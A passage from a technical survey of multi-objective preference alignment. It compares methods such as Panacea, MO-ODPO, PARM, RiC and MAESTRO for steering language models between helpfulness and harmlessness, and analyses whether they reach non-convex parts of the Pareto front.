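For example, suppose one policy gives the preferred and rejected responses probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.01 and 0.9. If β = 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the policies' DPO scores are −0.10 and −4.51, with an average of −2.30. An equal mixture of the policies scores −3.83, which is worse than that average. The conclusion still holds because we can average the policies' log-probabilities instead, which always gives a DPO score at least as good as the average of their scores.

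A bigger problem is that the theorem assumes optimality at every weight. It therefore assumes that one set of shared parameters can produce the best policy for every preference, which is the claim that needs support. For example, the same U, V, shared singular values and scaling factors must produce the best policy at both w = 0.2 and w = 0.8.

The proof doesn't use the singular value decomposition, so the same assumptions would lead to the same conclusion for a model that receives the preference weight in its prompt. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer Panacea's design.

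A partial argument supports a design like Panacea's. Under a KL penalty, the log-probability of each whole response in the best policy changes linearly with w, apart from a term shared by all responses to the prompt. But a language model predicts one token at a time, and a token's probability depends on all the responses that could follow it, so the best next-token log-probabilities generally change along curves. A deep network can turn a straight path through its parameters into curved changes in its outputs, but experiments are needed to tell whether it produces the right curves for thousands of prompts.

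Full expressiveness is also doubtful for a real model. Panacea freezes the original matrices and learns a correction to each one, built from ten pairs of directions. This may be enough for good results, and Zhong and colleagues found in preliminary tests that even smaller corrections performed about as well as full training. But a model needs much less flexibility to perform well than to represent every possible distribution over responses.

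### What "almost every preference" leaves out

The theorem's last sentence limits the result to "almost every preference". In mathematics, this phrase allows exceptions with a total probability of zero, such as a single weight in the range from 0 to 1. These exceptions can still account for most of the front.

In the earlier refuse-or-comply example without a KL penalty, a model that refuses whenever w is below 0.5 and complies whenever w is above 0.5 is optimal at every weight. It meets the theorem's guarantee but produces only the two ends of the front. The balances between them are optimal only at w = 0.5, so the proof's assumption that a missing stretch of the front must correspond to a range of weights is false here.

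A KL penalty closes this gap because each weight then has a single best policy, which changes continuously with w. If the trained model also changes continuously and is optimal at almost every weight, it must be optimal at all of them. It therefore reaches every point on the front of penalized scores, although evenly spaced weights may still give results that are bunched together.

Tchebycheff scalarization doesn't need convexity, because every Pareto optimal policy is best for some set of weights whatever the shape of the front. It still assumes that one model can be optimal at every weight. The theorem also applies the Tchebycheff cost to expected scores, whereas the RLHF objective in the paper's appendix applies it to each response before averaging. The two versions can select different policies, as with partial help and the coin toss. Zhong and colleagues found the method less suitable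 for RLHF because the highest possible reward is hard to determine. They tested it with DPO, where it did slightly worse than weighted sums.

The theorem still helps diagnose failures. If a shared model is flexible enough, it can serve one preference well without sacrificing another, because the model that is best on average is also best at almost every weight. When a conditioned model does worse at w = 0.3 than a model trained only for that weight, the shortfall must come from limited capacity, incomplete training or too few training samples near 0.3. Developers can measure this shortfall by comparing the two models' weighted scores, without knowing the true front.

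### Putting the weight in the prompt

Writing the weight in the prompt is simpler because it needs no change to the model's architecture. Wang and colleagues used this approach as a baseline for CLP. They trained the baseline the same way but gave the weights as text, such as "factuality: 0.4" and "rouge: 0.6", repeating each number five times to make it stand out.

The prompted model's results were usually good but covered less of the front than CLP's. For a news story about the Super Bowl's television audience, the prompted model wrote the same summary at all three weights tested. When factual consistency had most of the weight, full CLP wrote that the event had attracted a huge audience, and at the other two weights it added the figure of 120.8 million viewers.

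Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger language model, also compared pairs of summaries for conciseness or quality. Full CLP's win rate was 11.6 percentage points higher than the prompted model's, and the attention-only version's was 16.5 points higher.

The prompted model's outputs clustered together because it had not fully learned to use the weight. The rewards were not the cause, since CLP trained on the same rewards and produced a wider range. More training helped somewhat, but the prompted model took about 60,000 steps to begin responding to the weight, while full CLP did so within 10,000. Using a larger model also helped. On one pair of rewards, the prompted model's results collapsed to a single point with 60 million parameters but were much more spread out with 770 million.

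These results don't show that changing the parameters is always better. CLP had more trainable parameters than the prompted model, and the version that copied only the final layer also collapsed. All of these models were tiny by today's standards, and a model that follows complex written instructions may interpret "80% harmless" much better than T5 did.

*HyperDPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the model the preference weight w through learned numbers instead of text. It adds eight artificial tokens to the start of the prompt, and a small network uses w to rescale the numbers that represent those tokens. The rest of the language model keeps its architecture. Training draws a weight and minimizes the weighted sum of the DPO losses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

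The 2024 version also had an optional penalty based on the angle between the weights and the losses, meant to help with inward-curving fronts. In the published version, *COS-DPO* (2025), Ren and colleagues describe the basic method without this penalty and note that a weighted sum finds the whole front when the front is convex.

One test of the method used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 entries with separate helpfulness and safety labels. With Alpaca-7B, the conditioned model's hypervolume was 0.1689, against 0.1687 for separately trained models, and training took 2.4 hours instead of 26. With the much smaller GPT-2, the hypervolumes were 0.1942 and 0.1767, respectively.

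These hypervolumes measure DPO losses on labelled pairs, not the scores of generated responses. They show that one model can fit both sets of labels about as well as eleven models can, but not whether it writes a suitably cautious answer when a user asks for one.

Ren and colleagues also derive a way to change β after training. Doubling it, for example, means averaging the log-probabilities of the trained model and the reference model. This could give users a second control, which sets how far the model departs from its original behaviour. The formula is exact for whole responses but approximate when applied one token at a time.

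### Labelling the winner for each weight

In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) presented multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), which combines a text prompt with response pairs that the model generates during training. MO-ODPO draws a weight, rounds it to one decimal place and adds it to the prompt. The model then writes two responses, and separate reward models score each for helpfulness and harmlessness. The response with the higher weighted score becomes the winner, and the model trains on the pair with the DPO loss.

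Unlike Panacea's DPO version, MO-ODPO doesn't need a fixed set of labelled pairs, and which of two responses wins can depend on the weight. If one response scores (0.9, 0.2) and the other (0.3, 0.7), the first wins when w, the weight on the first score, is above about 0.45, and the second wins below that.

But the label records only which response won, not by how much. In the refuse-or-comply example, complying wins at both w = 0.6 and w = 1, so these labels don't train the model to behave differently at the two weights. Intermediate results have to come from prompts and response pairs whose winners switch at different weights, or from stopping training early.

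Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on the helpfulness and harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues, using two small versions of Google's PaLM 2. They scored responses at eleven preference weights. MO-ODPO's front dominated those of a prompted model trained with reinforcement learning and most other baselines. The exception, which averaged two models trained separately with online DPO, scored higher on each objective but offered worse compromises between the two. MO-ODPO's results were spread fairly evenly along its front.

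The even spacing is notable because the KL penalty was very weak, with a strength of 0.01 for rewards that ran roughly from 0 to 1. Under ordinary RLHF with these settings, nearly all of the change in the refuse-or-comply example would happen between w = 0.48 and w = 0.52. With w in steps of 0.1, only w = 0.5 would give a result between the extremes. Averaging over many prompts probably explains much of the smoothness.

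Gemini 1.0 Ultra also compared 1,000 responses from each method, and MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15 percentage points higher than the baselines'. In one example, a user asks how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the MO-ODPO model advises against it and explains the risks. With 80% on harmlessness, it refuses and mentions fines and prison. Both answers are safe, but a user who wanted mostly helpfulness might have expected a larger difference. With the same 80% weight on helpfulness, the prompted model trained with reinforcement learning gives advice on making a fake résumé.

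### Which weights should training use?

The average over weights depends on how often each weight is drawn. Most of these methods draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter controls how the weights are spread. With two objectives, a concentration of 1 makes all weights equally likely. Lower concentrations make weights near 0 and 1 more likely, and higher concentrations make weights near 0.5 more likely. At a concentration of 1, 20% of draws fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1. At 0.3, about 57% do, and only about 9% fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

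Gupta and colleagues found that a poorly chosen concentration can cause two kinds of collapse. On helpfulness and harmlessness, a low concentration produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On Reddit summaries, a high concentration produced a model whose results stayed close to one point. They got the best results with a concentration of 1 for helpfulness and harmlessness and 0.7 for Reddit summaries.

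Training caused both kinds of collapse, since other concentrations gave a wider range with the same rewards. The two-behaviour model may still have lost little on its weighted objective. If the front between its ends is nearly straight, one of the extremes scores almost as well as the intermediate balances at every weight, so learning those balances would improve the objective only slightly.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model. Favouring the extreme weights could spread the results out further, but sometimes slightly lowered quality. In their experiments, CLP was much less sensitive to this choice than prompting. A developer who uses prompts therefore has to tune the concentration for each new task, which requires measuring the front.

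Prompting has remained in use as models have improved. MAESTRO, a 2026 method from Lee and colleagues, adds a description of each objective after the percentages in the prompt. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) instead infers suitable weights from each prompt. Users then don't have to choose a number, which Zhong and colleagues had noted is difficult, but the software sets the balance for them.

### Steering a frozen model

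All of the methods so far train the model that writes the response. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, leave that model unchanged and train a smaller one to guide it. At each step, both models assign probabilities to the next token, and the software combines them:

p(token) ∝ p_base(token) · p_guide(token | w)^(1/β)

Suppose the frozen model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, while the guide, at a low helpfulness weight, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With β = 1, multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.06 for "Sure" and 0.36 for "Sorry", which rescale to 0.14 and 0.86.

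The guide is a language model used as a reward model. Its reward for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the tokens, so it can score each token as the response is generated. Training samples a preference weight, computes one loss on pairs labelled for helpfulness and another on pairs labelled for harmlessness, and minimizes their weighted sum. The loss resembles DPO's but uses no reference model.

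Like Panacea, PARM includes the preference weight in a low-rank correction, but in PARM the weight controls a full 4 × 4 matrix that combines four directions on one side with four on the other. Panacea's design is a special case in which each objective controls one pair of directions. When Lin and colleagues replaced PARM's design with Panacea's in their guide, keeping the number of parameters similar, hypervolume fell from 113.4 to 101.8 and the mean inner product fell from 2.59 to 1.62.

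The table compares PARM with GenARM, an earlier method that trains a separate guide for each objective and combines their predictions. In each row, both methods use guides of the same size. The first two rows use helpfulness and harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. The third uses the data from Bai and colleagues and adds humour as an objective.

| Frozen model | Guide size | Hypervolume, GenARM | Hypervolume, PARM | Inner product, GenARM | Inner product, PARM |
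|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 7B | 99.3 | 113.4 | 0.80 | 2.59 |
| Alpaca-65B | 7B | 114.8 | 121.7 | 1.81 | 3.46 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.1B | 44.4 | 82.1 | 0.93 | 1.42 |

Reward models scored generated responses in all three tests, so these results are more informative than fronts drawn from DPO losses. Lin and colleagues describe the rise in inner product from 0.80 to 2.59 as a 223.8% improvement. The reward scores have no natural zero, so this percentage means little, and the rise of 1.79 points is more meaningful. Lin and colleagues also report that PARM's results were more evenly spread than GenARM's, which had clusters and gaps.

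In one example, the user asks how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. With all the weight on helpfulness, the guided model lists methods. With all the weight on harmlessness, it tells the user not to do it and suggests looking for legal ways to save money. At equal weights, it offers steps to reduce the risk of getting caught, but the steps are to make accurate claims, document them and seek legal advice. A random choice between refusing and complying would not produce an intermediate response like this.

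Guiding takes much less compute than training a 65-billion-parameter model, but it slows every response because two models have to run. Both models must also use the same set of tokens. With three objectives, PARM took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens, compared with 48 seconds for GenARM's three guides.

According to Lin and colleagues, minimizing the weighted loss makes the guide Pareto optimal. This optimality concerns how well the guide ranks labelled pairs, not how helpful and harmless the guided model's responses are. Those responses also depend on the frozen model and on β, so the guide could cover the whole front for ranking while the guided model misses part of the front for helpfulness and harmlessness.

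## Can target scores, non-linear objectives or merged models reach what weights miss?

In the running example, a refusal scores (0, 1), compliance scores (1, 0) and partial help scores (0.4, 0.4), so no preference weight selects partial help. A model might still learn to give it if the user could ask for those scores directly, if training used a non-linear objective, or if a developer merged models trained for separate goals.

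Some papers on these methods claim to reach non-convex regions of the front. We can check such a claim by comparing a new policy with two known ones on either side of it. If the new policy lies above the straight line joining them, it scores higher than both under some weighted sum. If it lies below the line, it is better than choosing between them by coin toss only for someone who judges each response on its own or can't accept random behaviour.

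### Asking for a score instead of a weight

SteerLM, which Dong, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets users set levels for attributes such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. In training, a separate model rates existing responses on these attributes, and the language model learns to reproduce each response from a prompt that includes its ratings.

Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which Yang, Pan and colleagues published in 2024, uses reward-model scores in the same way:

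1. Score every response in a dataset for helpfulness and harmlessness.
2. Write the two scores into the prompt, and train the model to reproduce the response.
3. Ask the model for high scores, keep the new responses that turn out well, and train on those too.
4. When a user states a preference weight, convert it into target scores and put them in the prompt.

Step 2 never ranks one response above another. A model that learned it perfectly would follow this distribution for a prompt x and target scores s:

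π(y | x, s) = π_data(y | x) / P_data(s | x) if y has scores s, and 0 otherwise

Here π_data is the distribution of responses in the dataset, and P_data(s | x) is the share of responses to x that have scores s. Suppose the dataset has 100 responses to a prompt: 60 refuse, 39 comply and one gives partial help. If the user asks for (0.4, 0.4), this ideal model gives partial help every time. Pareto Conditioned Networks use the same principle in reinforcement learning.

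If the dataset contained useless and harmful answers, the same model would also produce one when asked for (0.1, 0.1). Target scores therefore let a user reach any kind of response in the data, but someone has to know which targets are on the front.

Controllable Preference Optimization, from Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), lets the user fix a level for some objectives and leave the others free. After a supervised stage, it trains on pairs of responses. The better response in a pair comes close to the requested levels and scores highly on the free objectives. With harmlessness fixed at level c, a response's value is roughly:

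r_help − λ · |r_harm − c|

At c = 0.4 and λ = 2, partial help is worth 0.4, complying 0.2 and refusing −1.2. Because this formula applies to each response separately, choosing randomly between refusing and complying doesn't help. Complying 60% of the time and refusing otherwise gives exactly the requested harmlessness on average, but its expected value is −0.36. If λ is below 1.5, the penalty is too weak and complying has the highest value.

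*ParetoHqD* (2025) changes the training data instead. It treats a preference as a direction in score space and fine-tunes on responses near the front in that direction. Selecting responses by dominance can keep partially helpful ones that a weighted sum would discard. But the comparison should be between responses to the same prompt, because a good answer to a cooking question may score highly on both objectives and so dominate every possible answer to a question about explosives.

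### Why a model can miss its target

If the dataset contains no response with the requested scores, the model has to generalize from other targets, and supervised training doesn't check whether the result scores as requested. Step 3 of RiC adds better examples, but only if the model already produces some. *One Model for All* similarly criticizes RiC for having no explicit mechanism for improving the policy beyond its data.

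A target may also be impossible to reach. There may be no response to a request for bomb instructions that scores 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, although many responses to a request for a recipe would. If the software uses the same targets for every prompt, they will be impossible to reach for some prompts and far too low for others.

A model can also average between behaviours. Suppose it has seen only refusals labelled (0, 1) and full answers labelled (1, 0), and a user asks for (0.5, 0.5). A network that interpolates smoothly between the two labels may refuse half the time and comply otherwise, so that its responses meet the target on average but not individually.

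Finally, a user who supplies only a weight can request only some targets. As the weight goes from 0 to 1, the conversion in step 4 traces one curve through score space. If that curve doesn't pass near partial help, the user can't request it.

In published tests, RiC's control over the trade-off ranges from effective to almost absent. *One Model for All* tested RiC at eleven preference weights on the helpfulness and harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues. The Kendall rank correlation between the stated preference and the resulting balance was 0.91, where 1 means the two are ranked in exactly the same order. RiC's hypervolume was 9.26, slightly above the 8.91 for averaging the parameters of separately trained models.

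On BeaverTails, *Evolutionary Soups* found that RiC barely responded to the preference. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the paper's figures imply that RiC's helpfulness stayed between about 0.87 and 0.90 and its safety between 0.03 and 0.11 at every weight. A model trained on safety alone scored 0.96 on safety, so much safer behaviour was achievable, but RiC reached only 0.11 even with all the weight on safety.

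In a three-objective test on assistant dialogues, RiC had the highest harmlessness score of any method when the preference was 60% harmlessness and 40% humour, but its score fell to 0.50 when the preference was 100% harmlessness. A user who asked for more harmlessness would therefore have received less, although these were single training runs and another run might give a better result.

### Multi-Objective Control

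Multi-Objective Control (MOC), the method in *One Model for All*, puts the preference weights in the prompt and also treats them as target scores. Its objective is:

c₁ · [w · J_help + (1 − w) · J_harm] − c₂ · max{0, MSE(R, p) − φ}

R is the pair of average rewards, p is the pair of weights (w, 1 − w), and MSE is the mean squared difference between them. The penalty applies only when this difference exceeds the tolerance φ, which was 0.1 in the experiments. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ sum to 1, and the algorithm recalculates them during training to look for an update that improves both terms.

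Such a penalty can make partial help the best choice. For example, when w = 0.5, the target is (0.5, 0.5). If both coefficients are also 0.5, refusing and complying each have a squared error of 0.25, which is 0.15 over the tolerance, so each is worth 0.25 − 0.075 = 0.175. Partial help has an error of 0.01, incurs no penalty, and is worth 0.2.

But a coin toss between refusing and complying has average rewards of (0.5, 0.5), so it also avoids the penalty and scores 0.25. Partial help scores higher only if the penalty applies to each response before averaging, which lowers the coin toss's score to 0.175. MOC's formal objective uses average rewards, but the efficient approximation used in training relies on the rewards of sampled responses. The paper doesn't discuss this difference, although it could determine whether the model learns to give partial help or to mix refusing and complying.

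MOC's targets also have no direct connection to the front. The software rescales each reward so that its running average is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5. A target of 0.5 is therefore one standard deviation below average, and the first term of the objective has to raise the reward above it. With two objectives, the penalty applies only when the pair of rewards is more than about 0.45 from the target, even though the targets for neighbouring weights are just 0.14 apart.

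Even so, the penalty made a large difference to steerability. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the preference kept in the prompt throughout.

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum and penalty | 10.91 | 0.96 |
| Weighted sum only | 6.33 | 0.56 |
| Penalty only | 1.87 | 0.02 |

With Llama 2 7B, MOC also had a higher hypervolume than RiC on helpfulness and harmlessness (10.22 against 9.26). Separately trained models reached 9.05, but they used only five sets of weights while MOC used eleven, and the extra points could account for some of that difference. MOC also kept the right order on four sets of weights that it had not seen in training.

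None of these experiments tested whether MOC's results lay in a non-convex region. In the illustrative example, Fishwood, an agent divides its time between fishing and collecting wood. MOC followed the stated preferences along the front, while separate agents trained on weighted sums let one objective dominate. But in that version of the task, the expected amounts of fish and wood add up to 100 everywhere on the front, so the front is a straight line. An agent that chose to fish with the right probability at every step could reach any point on it. The example shows that a target is useful for selecting among policies that tie under a weighted sum, but no weighted sum rules those policies out.

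The paper's sample answers don't resolve the question either. The helpfulness and harmlessness examples are about superpowers, colds and midwives. None is a dangerous request where a user might want an answer between a refusal and full instructions.

### Tchebycheff scalarization in Panacea

Panacea compares weighted sums and Tchebycheff scalarization more directly, because Zhong and colleagues trained the same design with each. Both versions used DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Sparsity and spacing measure how unevenly the results are spread, so lower values are better.

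| Starting model | Objective | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Weighted sum | 0.322 | 0.30 | 2.51 |
| Llama 1 | Tchebycheff | 0.317 | 0.95 | 3.25 |
| Llama 2 | Weighted sum | 0.337 | 0.36 | 3.12 |
| Llama 2 | Tchebycheff | 0.334 | 0.53 | 3.71 |

The Tchebycheff version was worse on all three measures with both models. The differences in hypervolume are tiny, but the results give no sign of a region that only the non-linear objective could reach.

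The DPO loss helps explain why. Take a pair in which the more helpful response is also the more harmful one, and let m be the model's implied reward for the first response minus that for the second. The two losses are:

L_help = −log σ(m) and L_harm = −log σ(−m)

As m varies, these losses trace a curve with no inward dent, so a weighted sum can select every point on it. Tchebycheff scalarization selects the same points but assigns them to different weights. At w = 0.6, the weighted sum gives m = 0.41 and Tchebycheff gives m = 0.28. With β = 0.1, the weighted sum raises the more helpful response's probability relative to the other's by a factor of about 58, and Tchebycheff raises it by a factor of about 17.

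A Tchebycheff objective could therefore make the change between behaviours less abrupt, but it adds no new balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for these disputed pairs. Testing whether it can reach non-convex parts of the front would require scores for generated responses instead of labelled pairs, with the largest shortfall calculated for each response.

### Moving the weights during training

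To get past the limits of fixed weights, Lu and colleagues propose two forms of dynamic reward weighting. The first starts from weights supplied by a person and encourages the model to expand the front. After each training step, the software tests the model and calculates ΔHV, the hypervolume its new scores add to the best results so far. It then multiplies every reward in the next step by:

0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV)

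This factor is the same for every response, so it can't change which response has the highest reward. If the weighted rewards for refusing, complying and partial help are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, doubling them gives 1, 1 and 0.8, and partial help still has the lowest reward. The factor can, however, strengthen an update or make the reward larger relative to a KL penalty.

The factor should have almost no effect with GRPO, one of the algorithms tested. GRPO normally compares several responses to the same prompt, subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation, so a factor common to all the rewards cancels out.

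The second method changes the weights themselves and doesn't use a person's preference. For each objective i, it calculates:

I_i = ∇J_i · (∇J_1 + … + ∇J_K)

This number is large when improving objective i also helps the others, or when its own gradient is still large. The method multiplies each weight by an exponential function of this number and rescales the weights to sum to 1. In the mathematics experiments, conciseness was quick to learn, while accuracy kept improving. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

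Changing the weights during training can help it get past a poor solution, but each update still follows a weighted sum. If the weights alternate quickly between 0.3 and 0.7 and each update is small, the combined effect is close to training at 0.5. If the weights eventually settle, the objective becomes a fixed weighted sum. Partial help does not become the best response in either case.

The changing weights improved results in several experiments. With GRPO, the gradient-based method matched the best fixed weighting's average accuracy of 0.836 while cutting the average response from 831 to 650 tokens and raising clarity from 0.948 to 0.980. Like the gains described earlier, this is evidence that training improved, but not that the front curves inward.

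These fronts also consist of versions of the model saved during training, so they show what the developer could choose from, not how a finished model would respond to a user's stated preference. The tasks are favourable too, because training for accuracy and training for clarity changed the model in similar ways. Lu and colleagues found limited gains with two other models for which shorter answers reduced accuracy.

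So neither Panacea's Tchebycheff version nor dynamic weighting produced a point that weighted sums demonstrably could not.

### Merging parameters

Rewarded Soups (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) trains a specialist model on each reward, then averages the models' parameters according to w. Zhong and colleagues used it as the baseline for Panacea.

Only the specialists need training, so a developer can create a new balance without further updates. The developer does have to store every specialist's parameters, which a conditioned model doesn't require, though these can be small adapters on a shared model.

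Because averaging models doesn't rank policies by a weighted sum, a blend of a refusing model and a complying one might give partial help even if no preference weight would select that answer. It might also refuse until w reaches 0.6 and then comply. The blends weren't tested during training, so they aren't guaranteed to be good or to follow the preference.

Bone Soups, a 2025 method, trains the starting models on combinations of rewards instead of single rewards. For example, one model could put 80% of the weight on helpfulness and the other could put 20% on it. The developer averages the two models equally to obtain w = 0.5. Reaching w = 0.9 would require shares of about 1.17 and −0.17, which extrapolates beyond the first model. Starting closer to the middle may give better compromises, but both models are still trained on weighted sums of the rewards.

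### Mixing next-token predictions

Multi-objective decoding, from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), leaves the specialists' parameters alone and combines their probabilities. The method follows from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The two specialists are:

π_help ∝ π_ref · exp(r_help / β)

π_harm ∝ π_ref · exp(r_harm / β)

Raising the first to the power w and the second to the power 1 − w, then multiplying them, gives:

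π_help^w · π_harm^(1 − w) ∝ π_ref · exp([w · r_help + (1 − w) · r_harm] / β)

The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted reward, so multi-objective decoding can replace training at every weight if the specialists are perfectly trained and whole-response probabilities are used. It also has the same limits as a weighted sum. If the reference model assigns equal probability to refusing, complying and partial help, the combined model at w = 0.5 and β = 0.05 gives partial help only 6% of the time.

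In practice, the software combines the probabilities one token at a time, which changes the result. Suppose a careful answer that scores (0.7, 0.7) replaces partial help, and β = 0.1. Full answers begin with "Sure", while refusals and careful answers begin with "I". The table compares the exact formula with token-by-token mixing at w = 0.5.

| Response | Exact formula | Token by token |
|---|---|---|
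| Refuse | 11% | 12% |
| Comply | 11% | 3% |
| Careful answer | 79% | 86% |

The harmlessness specialist almost always begins with "I", and the helpfulness specialist sometimes does when it gives a careful answer. When the software combines their predictions for the first token, it can't reflect that the two models would usually continue differently after "I". Here the error happens to favour the careful answer, but it could also favour a poor one.

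### Evolving the merge

*Evolutionary Soups* also starts with specialists but can blend them differently for each prompt and layer. In each layer of the language model, a small gating network takes the current hidden state (the numbers that represent the text so far) as input and computes how much each specialist should contribute. A request for a recipe can therefore get a different blend from a dangerous request.

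Letting the blend depend on the prompt can improve the weighted score. Before building the gating networks, the researchers searched for the best fixed blend for each prompt. This raised the score by up to 13.1% on BeaverTails and 24.7% on summarization, compared with setting the shares equal to the user's preference. No method that chooses a blend from the prompt alone could do better than this search.

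An evolutionary algorithm trains the gating networks while the specialists stay frozen:

1. Create a population of random gating networks. The BeaverTails experiment used 20.
2. Produce new networks by combining the parameters of two parents and adding random changes.
3. Score parents and offspring on a fresh set of prompts.
4. Discard networks that others dominate, then keep those that add most to the hypervolume.
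5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The BeaverTails experiment ran for 30 generations.

When a user states a preference, the software picks the stored gating network with the best weighted score or the lowest Tchebycheff value. The networks themselves never receive the preference. Because step 4 doesn't use weighted sums, the population can in principle include policies from a non-convex region of the front. But if the final choice uses a weighted sum, it will never select them.

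The paper treats low Tchebycheff costs as evidence that the evolved networks reach non-convex parts of the front that gradient training can't. But it doesn't check whether any of these networks lies below the line between two others. Low costs don't show this, because good compromises have them on an outward-curving front too.

The BeaverTails results suggest that the important new policies lie above the line between the two specialists. The published scores imply about (0.06, 0.96) for the safety specialist and (0.98, 0.04) for the helpfulness specialist, so a coin toss between them would score about (0.52, 0.50). The evolved network with the lowest Tchebycheff cost at w = 0.5 scored at least 0.59 on both objectives. This beats the coin toss, but a weighted sum at w = 0.5 also ranks this network above either specialist.

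This undermines the explanation for why gradient training did worse. The evolved networks were compared with HoE, which uses gradients to train the networks that choose between specialists. At equal weights, HoE's weighted score was 0.514 and the evolved networks' was 0.613. If HoE could represent the evolved policy and its training had maximized the weighted sum, it would have scored at least as high. Its lower score must therefore come from training or from differences between the two designs.

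### Would a coin toss have done as well?

The table extends the comparison to eleven evenly spaced weights on BeaverTails. Higher weighted scores and lower Tchebycheff costs are better. The two coin-toss rows are calculated from the published results, using the best probability at each weight. The first uses only the two specialists, and the second adds the evolved network with balanced scores, assuming it scores 0.595 on both objectives, its lowest possible values.

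| Method | Mean weighted score | Mean Tchebycheff cost |
|---|---|---|
| RiC | 0.491 | 0.467 |
| A separate model for each weight | 0.709 | 0.236 |
| HoE | 0.743 | 0.189 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.750 | 0.190 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.751 | 0.202 |
| Coin toss: two specialists | 0.761 | 0.152 |
| Coin toss: specialists and one balanced network | 0.769 | 0.136 |
| *Evolutionary Soups* | 0.776 | 0.135 |

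Tossing a coin between the two specialists beats Rewarded Soups, multi-objective decoding and HoE on both measures. Always using the better specialist gives the same weighted score as the coin toss, 0.761. The blends were often worse than the models they came from. At equal weights, for example, multi-objective decoding scored 0.463, while either specialist would have scored about 0.51.

The evolved networks do better than choosing between the two specialists, but almost all of their advantage in Tchebycheff cost comes from one good balanced policy. Tossing coins to choose among that policy and the two specialists gives nearly the same average cost as the whole evolved set. The remaining networks may still help users who want a predictable intermediate answer, but the experiment didn't measure that.

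Selection by weighted score also leaves much of the evolved set unused. For weights from 0 to 0.3, the published scores lie on a straight line, as they would if the software had chosen the same safety-focused network each time. The same happens at the helpful end for weights from 0.7 to 1, so only three of the eleven weights appear to give anything in between. Choosing by Tchebycheff cost uses more of the set. At w = 0.2, it selects a network with a cost of 0.149, compared with 0.187 for the safety-focused one.

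The benefit of choosing a different blend in each layer depended on the language model. With Llama 2 7B, using the same blend in every layer reduced the hypervolume from 0.807 to 0.654. Choosing randomly between the two specialists, at eleven evenly spaced probabilities, would give about 0.68. With Qwen2 7B, the hypervolume fell only from 0.888 to 0.871.

The separately trained models are a poor upper bound in this experiment. With all the weight on safety, the separate model scored 0.65 and the safety specialist used for merging scored 0.96. Both had the same objective, so the separate model clearly scored far below what it could have reached. Most methods had only one training run, while Rewarded Soups and the evolved networks had three.

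The sample responses don't show that the method can reach non-convex parts of the front either. For each prompt, the paper shows the response with the highest weighted score at w = 0, w = 0.5 and w = 1, so it could not show a response that no weight selects. For example, when the user asks how to hack a computer network, the balanced response refuses and suggests ways to learn about network security. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores are (0.65, 0.74), well above the line between the most helpful response at (0.91, 0.18) and the safest at (0.30, 0.79).

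A single conditioned model could learn to give constructive intermediate answers from an ordinary weighted sum. To justify replacing the specialists, its average scores should at least match those from choosing a specialist by coin toss. To improve on that, it has to give constructive intermediate answers reliably, and the evaluation has to score each response individually.

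## Do conditioned language models cover the front or settle into a few behaviours?

Published results are mixed. On BeaverTails, one conditioned model produced a better front than merged specialists and other single models did. Another conditioned model, built on the same language model and trained on the same data, behaved almost the same way whatever the preference weight. Training explains much of this difference, but the rewards, the decoding method or the weighted objective itself can also cause a model's results to cluster.

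### Training on the worst-served preferences

The broad front came from MAESTRO, the method from Lee and colleagues that states the preference as percentages in the prompt and then describes each objective. The language model is Llama-2-7B with low-rank adapters. MO-ODPO and Panacea draw their training weights from a fixed distribution, whereas MAESTRO keeps changing the distribution so that the model practises more on the preferences it currently serves worst:

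max over models, min over α: E_{w ~ Dir(α)} [ w · J_help(π_w) + (1 − w) · J_harm(π_w) ]

Dir(α) is the Dirichlet distribution described earlier, now with a separate concentration for each objective. Raising only the concentration for helpfulness shifts the draws towards helpfulness. An "adversary" adjusts the concentrations while the model trains:

1. Draw eight prompts, each with its own weight, and generate a response to each.
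2. Compare each response's helpfulness and harmlessness with those of the other seven, on a scale from 0 to 1. Combine the two results using that response's weight.
3. If large shares for an objective went with poor results, raise that objective's concentration. If they went with good results, lower it.
4. Draw 64 prompts with weights from the adjusted distribution, and train the model on the ordinary weighted reward using PPO.

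The comparison in step 2 stops a reward model with a wide numerical range from dominating the adversary. Lee and colleagues call the resulting update a heuristic because it follows the formal objective only approximately. They use a distribution over weights because an adversary that chose only the worst weight would train one preference at a time and switch abruptly whenever the worst one changed.

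### A better front with shorter ends

The table shows harmlessness and helpfulness results on BeaverTails, measured at eleven evenly spaced weights and averaged over five random seeds. The return is the weighted sum of the two reward scores. The best-served return is calculated as the worst-served return plus the published gap between the two.

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst-served return | Best-served return | GPU-hours |
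|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.760 | 1.921 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.407 | 2.410 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.293 | 2.325 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.315 | 1.560 | 20.37 |
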